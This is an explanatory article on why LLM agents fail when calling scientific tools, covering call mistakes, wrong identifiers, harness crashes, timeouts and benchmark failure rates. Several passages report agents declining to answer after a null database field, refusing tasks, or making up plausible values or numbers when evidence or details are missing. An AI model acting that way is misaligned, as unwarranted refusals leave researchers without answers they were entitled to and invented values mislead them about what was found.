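# How LLM agents fail when they call scientific tools: failed calls and refusals to answer

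## How an agent uses scientific tools to answer a question

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in response to other text. On its own, it can answer a scientific question only from what it learned in training, which covers textbook material well but includes very little about a crystal or protein that few people have written about. An LLM agent connects the model in a loop to other programs, called tools. Before answering, the model can use these tools to look up a database record, search the literature or start a calculation, and it reads each result before writing more.

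Users readily notice two kinds of failure in LLM agents that call scientific tools. In one, a tool call fails and the run breaks down. In the other, the agent reports that no information is available, although it retrieved some. Knowing the steps from question to answer helps show where both failures start.

Tools are worth this trouble because a model's answers without them can be far off. In *AGAPI-Agents*, Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model from OpenAI on band gaps. A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it determines, for example, which light a solar cell can absorb. The test materials were 57 crystals with deliberate defects and 60 hypothetical compounds, so the model was very unlikely to have memorised them. Without tools, its answers were off by an average of 1.86 electronvolts (eV) for the defective crystals and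 1.25 eV for the hypothetical compounds, and they clustered near the textbook value for the undamaged crystal. With tools, the error was close to zero, but this was guaranteed because the agent called the same prediction model that supplied the reference values. The result without tools is not affected by this overlap.

### The loop

A run begins when the harness, the software around the model, places the question and a set of tool descriptions in the model's context, which is the text available to the model when it writes. *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large library of scientific tools in which every description gives the tool's name, a summary of what it does, a list of its parameters and an outline of the data it returns. Each parameter has a type, an explanation and a mark showing whether the call must include it. Apart from what it picked up in training,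 the model has no other information about the tool, so it is unlikely to allow for a limitation that the description omits.

The model writes a tool call, a structured record containing a tool's name and arguments. The harness, not the model, runs the call and adds the result to the context as text. The model then writes either another call or the final answer. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

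Many systems use a common format for these messages, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client runs on the harness's side and a server on the tool's side. The client fetches the list of tools from the server, forwards the model's call, and returns the result to the model.

Some questions need one trip round the loop and others need dozens. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review, describes an early agent called MAPI-LLM that handled the question "If Mn2FeO3 is not metallic, what is its band gap?" in two steps, checking first whether the compound was a metal and then retrieving the gap. Compare that with the run that Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, report from November 2026. A short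 request for an untried solar-cell material led their agent through 45 tool calls in 4 minutes and 20 seconds. Long runs leave more room for trouble. If each call failed 2% of the time, independently of the others, a run of 45 calls would get through without a single failure only about 40% of the time. (The 2% is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, and a good agent can recover from many failed calls.)

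### What stands behind a tool

Scientific tools differ in what they return and, more to the point here, in what it means when they return nothing.

A curated database holds records from people or earlier calculations. Looking something up is quick and exact, but only works if the database has a record of it. A literature search returns papers or passages, and the model has to extract the value from them. An empty search is weak evidence that no relevant paper exists, because the right paper may use another name for the compound or be behind a paywall. In the solar-cell run, the agent could not get the full text of the 2011 paper on the compound it had chosen, and it noted in its answer that everything it took from that paper came from the abstract.

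A trained property predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates a material's property from an input such as its crystal structure. It returns a number for any valid structure, even one that nobody has recorded, but the number may be inaccurate. Given only the structure, the predictor in Pires and colleagues' system estimates band gaps with an average error of 0.17 eV relative to values from a more computationally demanding calculation. Simulation codes do that sort of calculation directly from physical equations. They can also handle unrecorded materials, but they take longer, and a calculation may never converge on a result.

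In practice, most scientific tools are lookups. Of the 2,777 tools in ToolUniverse in July 2026, Gao and colleagues classed 2,421 as datasets and only 89 as machine-learning models. When an agent using that library gets a "nothing found" result, it will usually mean that one collection has no matching entry.

Several layers separate the model from any of these resources:

```
model → harness → wrapper → API → database, predictor or simulation
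```

The wrapper is the code that translates a tool call into a request and returns the result. The API (application programming interface) is the interface through which a database or program accepts requests from other software. Wrappers do not correspond one to one with API routes. AGAPI, the materials platform of Lee and colleagues, has 28 wrappers for 18 API routes because some wrappers combine several routes or process the data on the way.

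Wrappers also contain small design choices that affect what the model reads. For example, one ToolUniverse wrapper searches ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, for molecules similar to a given one. By default, it applies a similarity threshold of 80 and requests at most 20 results. The tool's description lists both defaults, so a model can change them, but one that overlooks the limit may mistake 20 results for the complete set.

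### Systems in use in 2026

Researchers can use an agent made for their field, such as Biomni for biomedicine, or connect a general-purpose agent to scientific tools through something like ToolUniverse. The general-purpose agent is often a coding assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI. Pires and colleagues, for example, connected Claude Code to Alexandria, their database of about 15 million calculations on crystals, and to their prediction models and literature search.

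Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches on 60 questions that require looking things up in biomedical databases:

| Agent | Without ToolUniverse | With ToolUniverse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| Codex | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 74.4% | not tested |

The ranking against Biomni deserves some caution because the question set is small and ToolUniverse's own developers made the comparison. The gain within each general-purpose agent is more convincing because the underlying model and the questions stayed the same. Even the best combination failed to give the right answer to about one question in fourteen.

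### A worked example: the band gap of cuprous oxide

The tools, record number and predicted value in this example are invented, though each step has a counterpart in real systems. A researcher asks for the band gap of cuprous oxide. The agent has a tool that resolves names, a tool that queries a materials database, and a predictor.

Databases file compounds under identifiers, so the agent starts by turning the name into one.

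```
call:    {"name": "resolve_compound",
          "arguments": {"compound": "cuprous oxide"}}
result:  {"formula": "Cu2O", "record_id": "mat-0417"}
```

This call can fail outright if the model leaves out the argument or gets the tool's name wrong. It can also succeed but return the wrong compound. If the researcher had written "copper oxide", the resolver might have returned CuO, which has a different band gap, and every later step would have run without error on the wrong material. The resolver might also find no match, perhaps because it lists the compound only as "copper(I) oxide", and the agent could already conclude from this that no information exists.

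With the identifier in hand, the agent queries the database. Here are the call and its result in MCP's format, minus some bookkeeping fields:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_property",
            "arguments": {"record_id": "mat-0417",
                          "property": "band_gap"}}}
```

```json
{"content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "record mat-0417: band_gap_eV = null"}],
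 "isError": false}
```

The call worked, but the band-gap field in the database's record for the compound is empty. The real Cu2O has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues looked up 54 materials in JARVIS-DFT, the database behind their agent, and found a band gap calculated with their preferred method for every material except Cu2O.

An agent is most likely to give up at this point, when the database returns null for the band gap of cuprous oxide. If it concludes that the band gap is unknown, it has mistaken an empty field in one database for a gap in scientific knowledge. Physicists have been studying this compound for about a century.

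A malformed query looks different. Suppose the model had asked for "bandgap" without the underscore:

```json
{"content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "Unknown property 'bandgap'. Use 'band_gap'."}],
 "isError": true}
```

Under the Model Context Protocol, the client should pass an error like this to the model, which can then correct the call. Errors in the request itself, such as the name of a tool that does not exist, are reported separately, and the client may choose not to pass them on. If it doesn't, the model may never receive the reason its call returned nothing. There is also no standard way to report a missing record. Developer guidance for the protocol says to flag it as an error, while AGAPI returns a plain null, as in the example.

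A null leaves the predictor to try.

```
call:    {"name": "predict_band_gap",
          "arguments": {"record_id": "mat-0417"}}
result:  {"band_gap_eV": 1.2, "source": "predicted",
          "typical_error_eV": 0.2}
```

An agent may never get this far. With thousands of tools available, it usually has to search for the ones it needs, and if the search doesn't find the predictor, the model won't have the description it needs to write a call. The predictor may also run on a separate server that is down. Many real predictors require the crystal structure as input instead of the record number used in the invented example, so the agent must first fetch the structure and copy it into the call unchanged.

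Designers can write the choice of tool into the program instead of leaving it to the model. In *LLEMA* (2025), a system that searches for new materials, the program queries the Materials Project, a public database of computed properties, and uses a trained predictor whenever the database has no value. The Alexandria agent had no such rule, and the model itself chose to run the predictor for a compound with no stored gap.

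Finally, the agent should tell the researcher that the database has no band gap for Cu2O, and that a prediction model gives about 1.2 eV with a typical error of 0.2 eV. If the agent leaves out the word "prediction", the researcher may mistake the number for a measurement.

### How a run can end

Every run of the example ends in one of four ways:

- a correct answer, with a value that is right and a true account of where it came from;
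- a wrong answer, such as the gap of CuO, or a number that the model recalled or made up after a lookup failed;
- an abstention, in which the agent declines to answer because it judges the evidence insufficient;
- no usable output, because the run crashed, hit its step limit or trailed off before an answer.

Whether an agent's answer is correct depends on what it is compared with. For 53 materials, Lee and colleagues' agent reported exactly the band gaps in the database, but these values differed from the experimental ones by about 0.5 eV on average, and by about 1 eV for oxides. The error came from the calculations used to fill the database, not from the agent.

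Abstaining is the right response to a question about a made-up compound, but it would be a mistake after the null in the example, because the agent could still call the predictor. Test scores often hide this difference. In the ToolUniverse comparison, an abstention counted as a wrong answer, and so did a reply that the scoring program could not read. Lee and colleagues asked their agent about 30 materials that were not in the database, most of them fictional or chemically implausible, and 12 of the replies fit no category because they contained neither a number with units nor a clear refusal.

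A run can also fail even when every tool works. At its most predictable setting, the same agent completed a task on a defect in silicon in only seven of ten runs. Its developers describe runs in which it stopped to ask the user for clarification and never did the work.

Failures are either loud or silent. A loud failure produces an error that the agent or the user can see. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chemistry run in which the agent left out a parameter, received an error message and repeated the call with the parameter filled in. In a silent failure, the call appears to succeed, but the result is incomplete or altered and nothing in it shows this. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), an audit of ToolUniverse, gives the example of an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent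 then presents as "the records". The null for cuprous oxide was neither kind of failure, because the wrapper accurately passed on an empty field. Any mistake after that would have been the model's own.

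## Mistakes in making the call

A call can be wrong before any database or program receives it. On the cuprous oxide question, the model could make mistakes like these:

| Mistake | Example | Can a check against the tool's description catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No call | The model answers from memory | No |
| Wrong tool | It searches the literature instead of the database | No |
| Nonexistent tool | `get_properties` instead of `get_property` | Yes |
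| Missing parameter | No `record_id` | Yes |
| Wrong type | The number `417` where the tool expects text | Yes |
| Wrong unit | A pressure of 5, meant in gigapascals, for a tool that expects kilobars | No |
| Wrong identifier | `mat-0471` instead of `mat-0417` | No |

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check of this kind. Before a call runs, a short program checks that the tool is on the list of available tools, that the argument names match the ones the tool declares, and that each value has the right type and is in the allowed range. It rejects a call that fails any of these tests. Because the program has no information about the task, it accepts any well-formed call, including one for the wrong compound. Stricter types let it catch more errors. For example, if the tool's description lists the allowed values for `property`, the program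 can reject an unlisted value such as "bandgap" before the call reaches the database.

Errors in the form of a call seem to be getting rarer. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a test of tool use outside science, GPT-5 left out required parameters 8.7 times per task at one difficulty level, compared with 0.7 times for the later GPT-5.4. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the main difficulty has moved from syntax to meaning. Models in that benchmark also made different kinds of errors. Grok-4 chose the wrong tool 24% of the time and seldom refused a task, while Gemini 2.0 Thinking chose the wrong tool 8% of the time but refused about a quarter of the time.

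Failing to call a needed tool may be the most common mistake in tool selection. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), which mostly tested small models, counted this error more often than any other. For OpenAI's o1-mini, it made up 62% of selection errors, and calls to nonexistent tools made up another 36%. A missing call produces no error message, so a user may not notice that the agent answered from memory.

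Much less is known about unit errors. A type check accepts a number in the wrong unit. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of agents on bioinformatics studies, includes wrong units in its list of failure types, but it applies the list to agents' submitted answers, not their calls. An easy precaution is to put the unit in the parameter's name, as in `pressure_gpa`, so the model reads it when writing the call.

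### Wrong identifiers

Scientists use many names for the same thing and nearly identical names for different things. The human gene TP53 is number 7157 in the US gene database and 11998 in the official register of gene names, while its protein has the code P04637 in a protein database. If a model passes 11998 to the US gene database to look up TP53, the call is correctly formatted but contains the wrong identifier.

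Old names cause trouble too. Here are a correct and a faulty call to an invented tool that accepts only official gene symbols:

```
correct:  {"name": "get_gene", "arguments": {"symbol": "ASIP"}}
faulty:   {"name": "get_gene", "arguments": {"symbol": "AGTIL"}}
```

AGTIL is an outdated name for the gene ASIP. *BioHarness* (2026), which describes a system for answering biomedical questions, reports a case where a question used the old name and repeated literature searches returned unrelated genes. The system could answer correctly only after it called a tool that converts gene names to official symbols and got ASIP. Converting the name before searching takes one extra call.

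Using a different gene's name is more dangerous than using an outdated name, because the database will return a complete record for the wrong gene. *REPAIR* (2026) found such swaps in search queries written by a language model, including CDK6 for CDK4 and BCL1 for BCL2. General-purpose models can confuse these names because they differ by only one digit.

Chemistry has a harder version of this problem. A SMILES string writes a molecule as a line of text, with letters for atoms, digits for ring closures and parentheses for branches. The two calls below differ in one character:

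```
correct:  {"name": "predict_toxicity",
           "arguments": {"smiles": "CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O"}}
faulty:   {"name": "predict_toxicity",
           "arguments": {"smiles": "CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)N"}}
```

The first string is aspirin. In the second, a nitrogen atom replaces the last oxygen, which turns aspirin's acid group into an amide and gives a different compound. Both strings are valid, so a predictor would return a toxicity for either, and no error message would warn the agent.

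The model itself can't be relied on to catch such a mix-up. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven models about 896 approved drugs, using either the drug's name or its SMILES string. One chemistry model, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, correctly stated what a drug treats 38.8% of the time from the name but 2.1% of the time from the string. Even for the 62 drugs it could name correctly from the string, it got the use right only 3.2% of the time from the string alone. When Saadi and Wang paired a string with the name of a similar but different molecule, the models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the false pairs. An agent needs this same ability to notice that a string in its call doesn't match the drug in the question. The models were fairly small (at most 72 billion parameters) and had no tools, so the figures may not carry over to the best current agents.

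Database codes are also difficult because many are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) found that, after extra training, a model could match gene symbols to proteins in pairs it had not seen, but could not do the same with the opaque codes of two biomedical vocabularies. Gene symbols, unlike those codes, often resemble the names they abbreviate. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier and Platt, 2025) found that a model's exposure to a code best predicted whether it would get the code right. An agent therefore has to look up rarely used codes.

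In *PRAXIS*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write structured records from memory, without tools, and then checked the identifiers against databases. Of 30 drug records, 13 contained an error. Most errors were near misses, such as the code for a variant of the right drug with a hydrogen atom in another place, or a string that gave the wrong spatial arrangement of atoms. Three of 10 electron microscopy records also had errors, but the records for proteins, gene editing and large-scale molecular data, 10 of each, had none. These samples are small. Even if one in five records were wrong, a set of 10 would contain no errors about 11% of the time.

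Ma and colleagues use a program that checks every identifier and, if a drug record fails, searches ChEMBL by the drug's name. They report that this repaired all 13 drug records, but it is not entirely clear how, since two of the 13 errors were invalid references to papers, which a search by drug name would not obviously correct. Even so, an agent should start from the name and look up the code in the database, because models are much better with names than with codes.

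### When the model wrote the whole request

Early systems left more room for error because the model wrote the complete web address of each database request. In *GeneGPT*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) taught Codex, an older OpenAI model (not the current coding assistant of the same name), to write these addresses by giving it documentation and four worked examples for the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. On nine kinds of genomics question, the best version averaged 0.83, compared with 0.44 for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web.

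Jin and colleagues also classified 186 errors by hand, from both these questions and harder ones that needed several steps. In 19 cases, the model used the wrong database interface or none, for instance by searching a gene database for a disease. In 38, it chose the right interface but gave it wrong arguments, such as a search term in the field for a record number. Thirty of those 38 came from a single task, which asked for other names of the gene containing a given DNA sequence and so required a chain of calls. These two kinds of mistake make up a bit less than a third of the errors. In another 48 cases, the model failed to extract the answer from text that contained it.

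In the same study, the model failed on every task when it was given only the tool documentation. With just one worked example instead, it did about as well as with the full prompt, except on questions about matching DNA sequences. Current models probably depend less on examples, but adding one to a tool's description is an easy improvement.

Sze and Hassoun (2025), in *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks*, tested GPT-4o on eight standard ways of retrieving data from PubChem, a public database of chemical compounds. When they asked for the data directly, the model searched the web and never returned the full reference answer, though three answers were partly right. In one case it gave the wrong PubChem numbers for two drugs. When they asked it to write the web address for the request instead, it succeeded in three of the five cases they tried. For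 some of those requests, they had to give the model PubChem's own term for the operation.

In later systems, such as ToolUniverse, the wrapper builds the address and the model only fills in named fields. The model can no longer misspell part of an address, and a program can check the fields before anything runs. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because the models themselves also improved. The model still often supplies the value in a field, and if it enters the wrong molecule, the wrapper will send it.

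### Failures in a particle-physics workflow

DrSai, one of these later systems, analyses data for BESIII, a particle detector in Beijing. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *DrSai*) tested it on long workflows, dividing each measurement into a planning step and twelve sub-tasks, such as writing code to select collisions, submitting jobs to a computing cluster and fitting a curve to the result. They ran ten requests ten times with each of eight models.

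He and colleagues sorted the failures into eight types. Four concern the call itself: a missing call, an unnecessary call, a wrong or nonexistent tool, and arguments in the wrong structure. The others include variable names that do not exist in the data file, a badly formatted plan, and a reply from the wrong agent. In all five models originally tested, failures clustered around starting a call and writing its arguments. The models had little trouble picking out the physics parameters from the request. The researchers recorded only the first failure in each sub-task, so the distribution shows where trouble first arose, not how many calls failed in total.

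DeepSeek-R1 often didn't start a call. GPT-4o chose the right tool but wrote arguments the tool could not accept. Several models confused two agents with similar descriptions. They asked the agent that runs code to write job scripts, instead of asking the agent that writes code.

He and colleagues later added three newer models and concluded that more advanced models may fail because they reason too much. The evidence is weak because no experiment varied the amount of reasoning. Of the added models, DeepSeek-v4-flash did have trouble with structured output, but GLM-5.2 had the highest success rate of all the models.

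He and colleagues have stronger evidence on typed arguments. DrSai's model fills in a form with items such as the particle decay and the selection criteria, and ordinary code turns the form into a C++ analysis program, so the model does not have to write the program from scratch. When they switched this off, the success rate at that step fell to zero. They also built a database that maps the different spellings of a particle's name to one number, which is another example of identifier resolution. The system did better without the background documents it normally retrieved, at least with the one model they tried.

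### Copying molecules correctly

In *DrugCoding*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared their drug-discovery agent with three general coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi). In each of 1,250 test conversations, the agent had to write calls to a set of eight tools. A conversation passed only if every tool, every argument and the order of the calls matched a reference. Each agent was tested with seven underlying models, for a total of 8,750 evaluations per agent.

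| Reason for failure | DrugCoding | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken run or unreadable output | 58 | 226 | 367 | 529 |
| Wrong call structure | 28 | 143 | 116 | 125 |
| Wrong tool | 14 | 60 | 60 | 63 |
| Wrong argument only | 132 | 611 | 590 | 573 |
| **All failed evaluations** | **232** | **1,040** | **1,133** | **1,290** |

(Hu and colleagues' text gives no figures for call structure, so that row is the remainder of each total.)

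Fewer than 1% of evaluations failed because of tool choice with any agent, but copying the inputs accurately was harder. The general agents altered molecular strings in 398 to 494 calls each, compared with 111 for DrugCoding. Agents also often altered the editing mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts of a molecule a program may change. In one case the user supplied a mask with 36 entries, but Codex passed on 37 and Claude Code 38.

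DrugCoding may fail less often because its model doesn't have to copy molecules. In its normal workflow, the surrounding program stores each molecule the user supplies and inserts it into the call, so the model only has to refer to it, which is a sensible design for any scientific agent. Hu and colleagues say their results do not establish which component made the difference, because the prompts, model providers and handling of output also varied. The general agents worked through an added conversion layer, which may account for some of their unreadable output. Even with unreadable output excluded, they failed more than four times as often as DrugCoding.

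The underlying model also matters. With Kimi K3, all three general agents passed at least 96.8% of conversations, compared with 99.6% for DrugCoding. On a harder subset of 128 conversations, tested with three models, DrugCoding failed 8 of 384 evaluations. Two agents made for science, Claude Science and Rosalind Workbench, failed 13 and 15 of 384, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The test is also limited because nobody ran the calls. In one example, both science agents added a closing parenthesis and one more character to a molecular string. A real chemistry program would reject that string because the parentheses no longer match, and the agent could then correct it. The test scores this error the same as a change to another valid molecule, which would do more damage because the program would accept it.

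### Who is at fault

Researchers largely agree on what a faulty call looks like. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that independently made lists of tool errors overlap substantially. Researchers disagree about which of these errors to blame on the model.

Papers disagree about why agents call tools that don't exist. *Closed-World Resolution* treats these calls as the model's invention. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which draws on problem reports from software projects, traces them to badly configured function names and mappings. One user of AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together, reported that the framework tried to call functions named after the agents, a problem that a better model might not have fixed.

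Studies also classify timeouts differently. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts wrong tools and malformed arguments in the same category as correct calls to a service that doesn't respond. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses separate categories for tool choices that contradict the agent's reasoning, incorrect calls, and errors while the tool is running. The second approach is more useful for repairing an agent, since changing the model won't fix a server that is down. Because the categories differ, rates of "invocation errors" from different studies can't be compared directly.

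*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether mistakes in tool calls come from the model or from its inputs. The researchers took 600 runs for each of four older models and applied 15 alterations to the user's question, the tool descriptions or the results that tools returned. When a description stated the wrong data type, 20.5% to 24% of runs contained a value that broke the tool's specification. No other alteration raised that figure above 8%. Removing a detail from the user's question led to values that strayed from the task in 42% to 59% of runs. Invented parameter names stayed below 4% under every alteration, and they are the only errors the researchers attribute mainly to the model.

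This understates the model's share of the blame. When a user's question leaves out a detail, the model could ask for it, but Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to make up a plausible value instead, which hid the omission. Xiong and colleagues are more convincing on tool descriptions. When they deleted the explanations of required parameters, ToolLLaMA-v2 left out needed information in 22% of runs, about twice as often as under any other alteration. Before replacing a model that keeps getting its calls wrong, a developer should check that the tool's description is right.

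## When a failed call ends the run

The harness determines whether the agent can try again after a call fails. In most programming languages, a function that cannot finish its work raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program and describes the problem. If another part of the program catches the exception, the program continues from there; otherwise, it stops.

Here is a simple harness that catches nothing:

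```
repeat until the step limit:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply is an answer:
        return reply
    result = run_tool(reply.call)    # an exception here stops the program
    add result to context
```

Suppose the agent working on cuprous oxide calls the band-gap predictor while the predictor's server is down. `run_tool` raises an exception and the run ends. The model never receives the error, so it can't try another source. The user gets technical error text instead of an answer, and unless the harness saved the context, everything the agent had retrieved is lost.

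The remedy takes a few extra lines:

```
    try:
        result = run_tool(reply.call)
    except error:
        result = "Tool failed: " + error.message
    add result to context
```

The model now receives "Tool failed: connection refused" like any other result. It can retry the call, search the literature instead, or tell the researcher that the predictor was unavailable.

These lines catch only errors from running the tool. If the model writes a call that isn't valid JSON, the harness may raise an exception while reading it, before the `try` block. The request to the model can also fail, for instance when the provider's service is overloaded. A robust harness handles these errors too. But a wrapper that catches every exception and returns an empty list hides the failure, because the result looks the same as a successful call that found nothing.

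### Other ways to end without an answer

Many scientific agents write and run their own scripts, so they need software packages, reference files and correct file paths. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, gave agents the raw data from 20 published biology studies and asked them to reproduce the results by a prescribed method. These agents could install packages from the standard repositories and request access to other sites. One of the paper's failure categories, "environment setup failure", applies when the agent can't get its tools, packages, reference files or paths working and this blocks the analysis. *OmicsBench* uses the same category, but its agents had no network connection and could use only the software already on the machine.

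A call may also never return. The harness therefore needs a timeout, a limit on how long it waits, which is hard to set for scientific tools. A database lookup that has taken ten minutes has almost certainly failed, but a quantum-chemistry calculation may need hours. Calls can also fail because of rate limits. Many public databases reject requests from a program that sends too many in a short time, and an agent that looks up 50 compounds at once can easily exceed the limit. The wrapper code can wait and try again without involving the model.

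The harness adds each tool result to the context, which has a maximum size, so large results can overflow it. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on general web searches that required filling in large tables. It lists four basic failures that often ended a run: a faulty tool call, badly formatted output, a context that grew too long, and a refusal to answer. The context overflowed when the model wrote very long intermediate steps or got stuck in a loop. Some refusals occurred because the model judged the requested table too big for one reply. Koch and colleagues' harness avoids overflow by automatically condensing the context when it is 90% full, but the agent may then lose a file path or an identifier that it needs later.

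Even if every call works, the agent can run out of steps or time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested agents on 1,078 chemistry tasks with 75 specialised tools, and they handled this differently from the two biology benchmarks:

| Test | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 24 hours or 5,000 messages per run | The run ends, and any required file not yet written scores zero |
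| *OmicsBench* | 30 minutes per subtask | The grader scores whatever answer file exists |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 to 100 tool calls per task, plus 5 to 30 minutes of computing for some simulations | The agent can only submit an answer |

The last design seems best for a researcher, since the agent can still report what it found. But an agent with too little evidence may submit a made-up value.

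An agent can also plan around a limit. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model GLM-5.3 had ten minutes of computing time to find the energy difference between two forms of a molecule. It timed one of the longer calculations, which took 58 seconds, before starting the others. All ten calculations finished in 573 of the 600 seconds, and the answer was close enough to the reference to count as correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned less carefully on another task, and the tool rejected four of its eight planned calculations because they exceeded the limit.

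Finally, the agent may finish its work but produce output that the next program can't read. On one BixBench3 task, Claude Opus 5 labelled columns "Col-0" and "Ct-1" instead of using the required names, such as `col0_gene_id`, so the grading program treated those columns as missing. An automated pipeline would have stopped there, though a biologist could probably have read the table. Format errors on three of the 20 tasks left the model in seventh place with a score of 0.41. Without those three tasks, it would have come second, at 0.455 compared with 0.458 for GPT 5.6 Sol.

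A harness can let the agent correct unreadable output instead of ending the run. In one mode of OmicsBench, when the harness cannot score an answer, it returns the answer to the agent with the reason, and the agent can fix it within three attempts.

### How often runs break down

Koch and colleagues ran 13 models on all 20 tasks, 260 runs in total. The runs averaged 6.8 hours and 695 model turns. GPT 5.5 then reviewed every run, including its own, and could assign each up to ten failure labels, such as setup failure, stopping early and repeating a failed command without changing the approach. The three highest-scoring models each received between 31 and 51 labels over their 20 runs, or roughly two per run, while the two lowest-scoring models each received between 102 and 117, or more than five per run.

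Stopping early was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs, and repeating a failed command was 2.2 times as common. Setup failures were also more common among the lowest-scoring runs. Of the 65 runs in the top quarter, only one stopped early and none got stuck repeating a command.

The method itself produces some of this pattern. The reviewing model had access to each run's score, so it may have checked low-scoring runs more closely for faults. A run that stops early also by definition lacks at least one required file, and a missing file scores zero. The result for repeated commands is more informative because repeating a command doesn't automatically lower the score, but a difficult task could cause both the repetition and the low score.

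OmicsBench divides each study into subtasks, and missing answers were less of a problem there. Its developers tested 14 combinations of model and harness and had a model label the failed attempts on 150 of the 662 subtasks. One attempt could receive several labels, so the percentages here are shares of labels, not of attempts. Stopping without a usable answer made up 13% of the labels for Grok 4.3 and at most 5% for every other combination. Submitting far too many or too few results was the most common failure in every combination, at 25% to 71% of labels.

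The easier conditions may explain part of the difference. The largest dataset in OmicsBench was 8.4 gigabytes, while the average in BixBench3 was 67 gigabytes. In BixBench3, models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on tasks with more than 100. Large files take longer to process, so a mistake late in the run leaves less time to start again.

The OmicsBench figures also leave out some broken runs. The benchmark's developers grouped descriptions of the failed attempts by similarity and found that two groups, of 221 and 158 attempts, were tool outages. They set these aside because the agents were not at fault. Based on the shares they report, the two groups made up about 9% of all failed attempts. The agents had no network connection, so the tools that went down were presumably part of the test setup, not remote databases. Leaving out outages makes sense when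 comparing models, but a researcher who wants to know how often a system will deliver an answer should count them.

In chemistry, Liu and colleagues classified 9,587 failed answers from 14 models. One category, "unusable output", covers cases where the agent submitted nothing or where the grading program could not read the submission. It was not the most common error at any of the four stages of research they tested:

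- In design, agents most often proposed a molecule that did not bind to its target as required.
- In synthesis, they most often proposed reaction conditions that differed from the published ones.
- In simulation, about 78% of failures were values outside the permitted error, which leaves at most 22% for unusable output and all other errors.
- In analysis, they most often chose a molecule with the right formula but the wrong structure.

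Three models, Ling-3.0-Flash, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Hy3-295B-A21B, often submitted unusable synthesis routes, though these seem to include chemically invalid routes as well as unreadable ones. All 14 models also made errors in simulation runs where every calculation finished within the budget. So preventing every breakdown would still leave most of the wrong answers in this benchmark.

### How failures compound over a run

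The chance that a long run finishes depends on how often calls fail and how often the agent recovers. Let *p* be the probability that a call fails, and *r* the probability that the agent recovers from a failed call. The agent gets past a call if the call succeeds, with probability 1 − *p*, or if it fails and the agent recovers, with probability *pr*. The sum is 1 − *p* + *pr*, or 1 − *p*(1 − *r*). If a run needs *n* calls and each is independent of the others, the probability that it completes is

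(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

The table shows the result if 5% of calls fail, which is an assumption for illustration:

| Number of calls | No recovery | Recovers from 33% of failures | Recovers from 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 84% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 51% | 90% |
| 45 | 10% | 22% | 80% |

With 20 calls, better recovery raises the completion rate from 51% to 90% even though the tools are no more reliable. When *p*(1 − *r*) is small, the completion rate is close to e^(−*np*(1 − *r*)), where *np*(1 − *r*) is the average number of failures per run that the agent doesn't recover from. Better recovery lowers that number from 0.67 to 0.1 in this example. Halving the number of calls, the failure rate or the share of unrecovered failures would each have about the same effect, so a developer can reduce whichever is easiest.

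The formula gives the probability that a run finishes, whether or not its answer is right. It also assumes that the run needs every call to succeed, although an agent can often finish even if one literature search fails.

For agents that write code, the table underestimates how many runs finish. The agent that made the most tool calls in OmicsBench averaged about 350 per task. With a 5% failure rate and 90% recovery, only 17% of such runs would finish, but missing answers were uncommon. To finish 95% of them at the same failure rate, an agent would have to recover from about 99.7% of failures. This is more plausible than it sounds, because many failed calls in this kind of work are scripts with a bug, which the agent can correct and rerun several times. A missing package on a machine with no network connection is much harder to get around.

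The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an outage makes many calls fail together. Suppose the server is down throughout 5% of runs and calls never fail otherwise. Then 95% of runs would complete, compared with 36% if each run made 20 calls that failed independently at the same 5% rate, without recovery. Retrying is useless during an outage, so an agent can recover then only if it has another source.

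The model's own mistakes tend to repeat as well. If it has misunderstood a parameter, it will probably make the same error in the next call, and a second retry is less likely to work than the first. The repeated commands in BixBench3 are an example. One fixed value of *r* can't describe both a brief network fault and a misunderstanding that lasts for the whole run.

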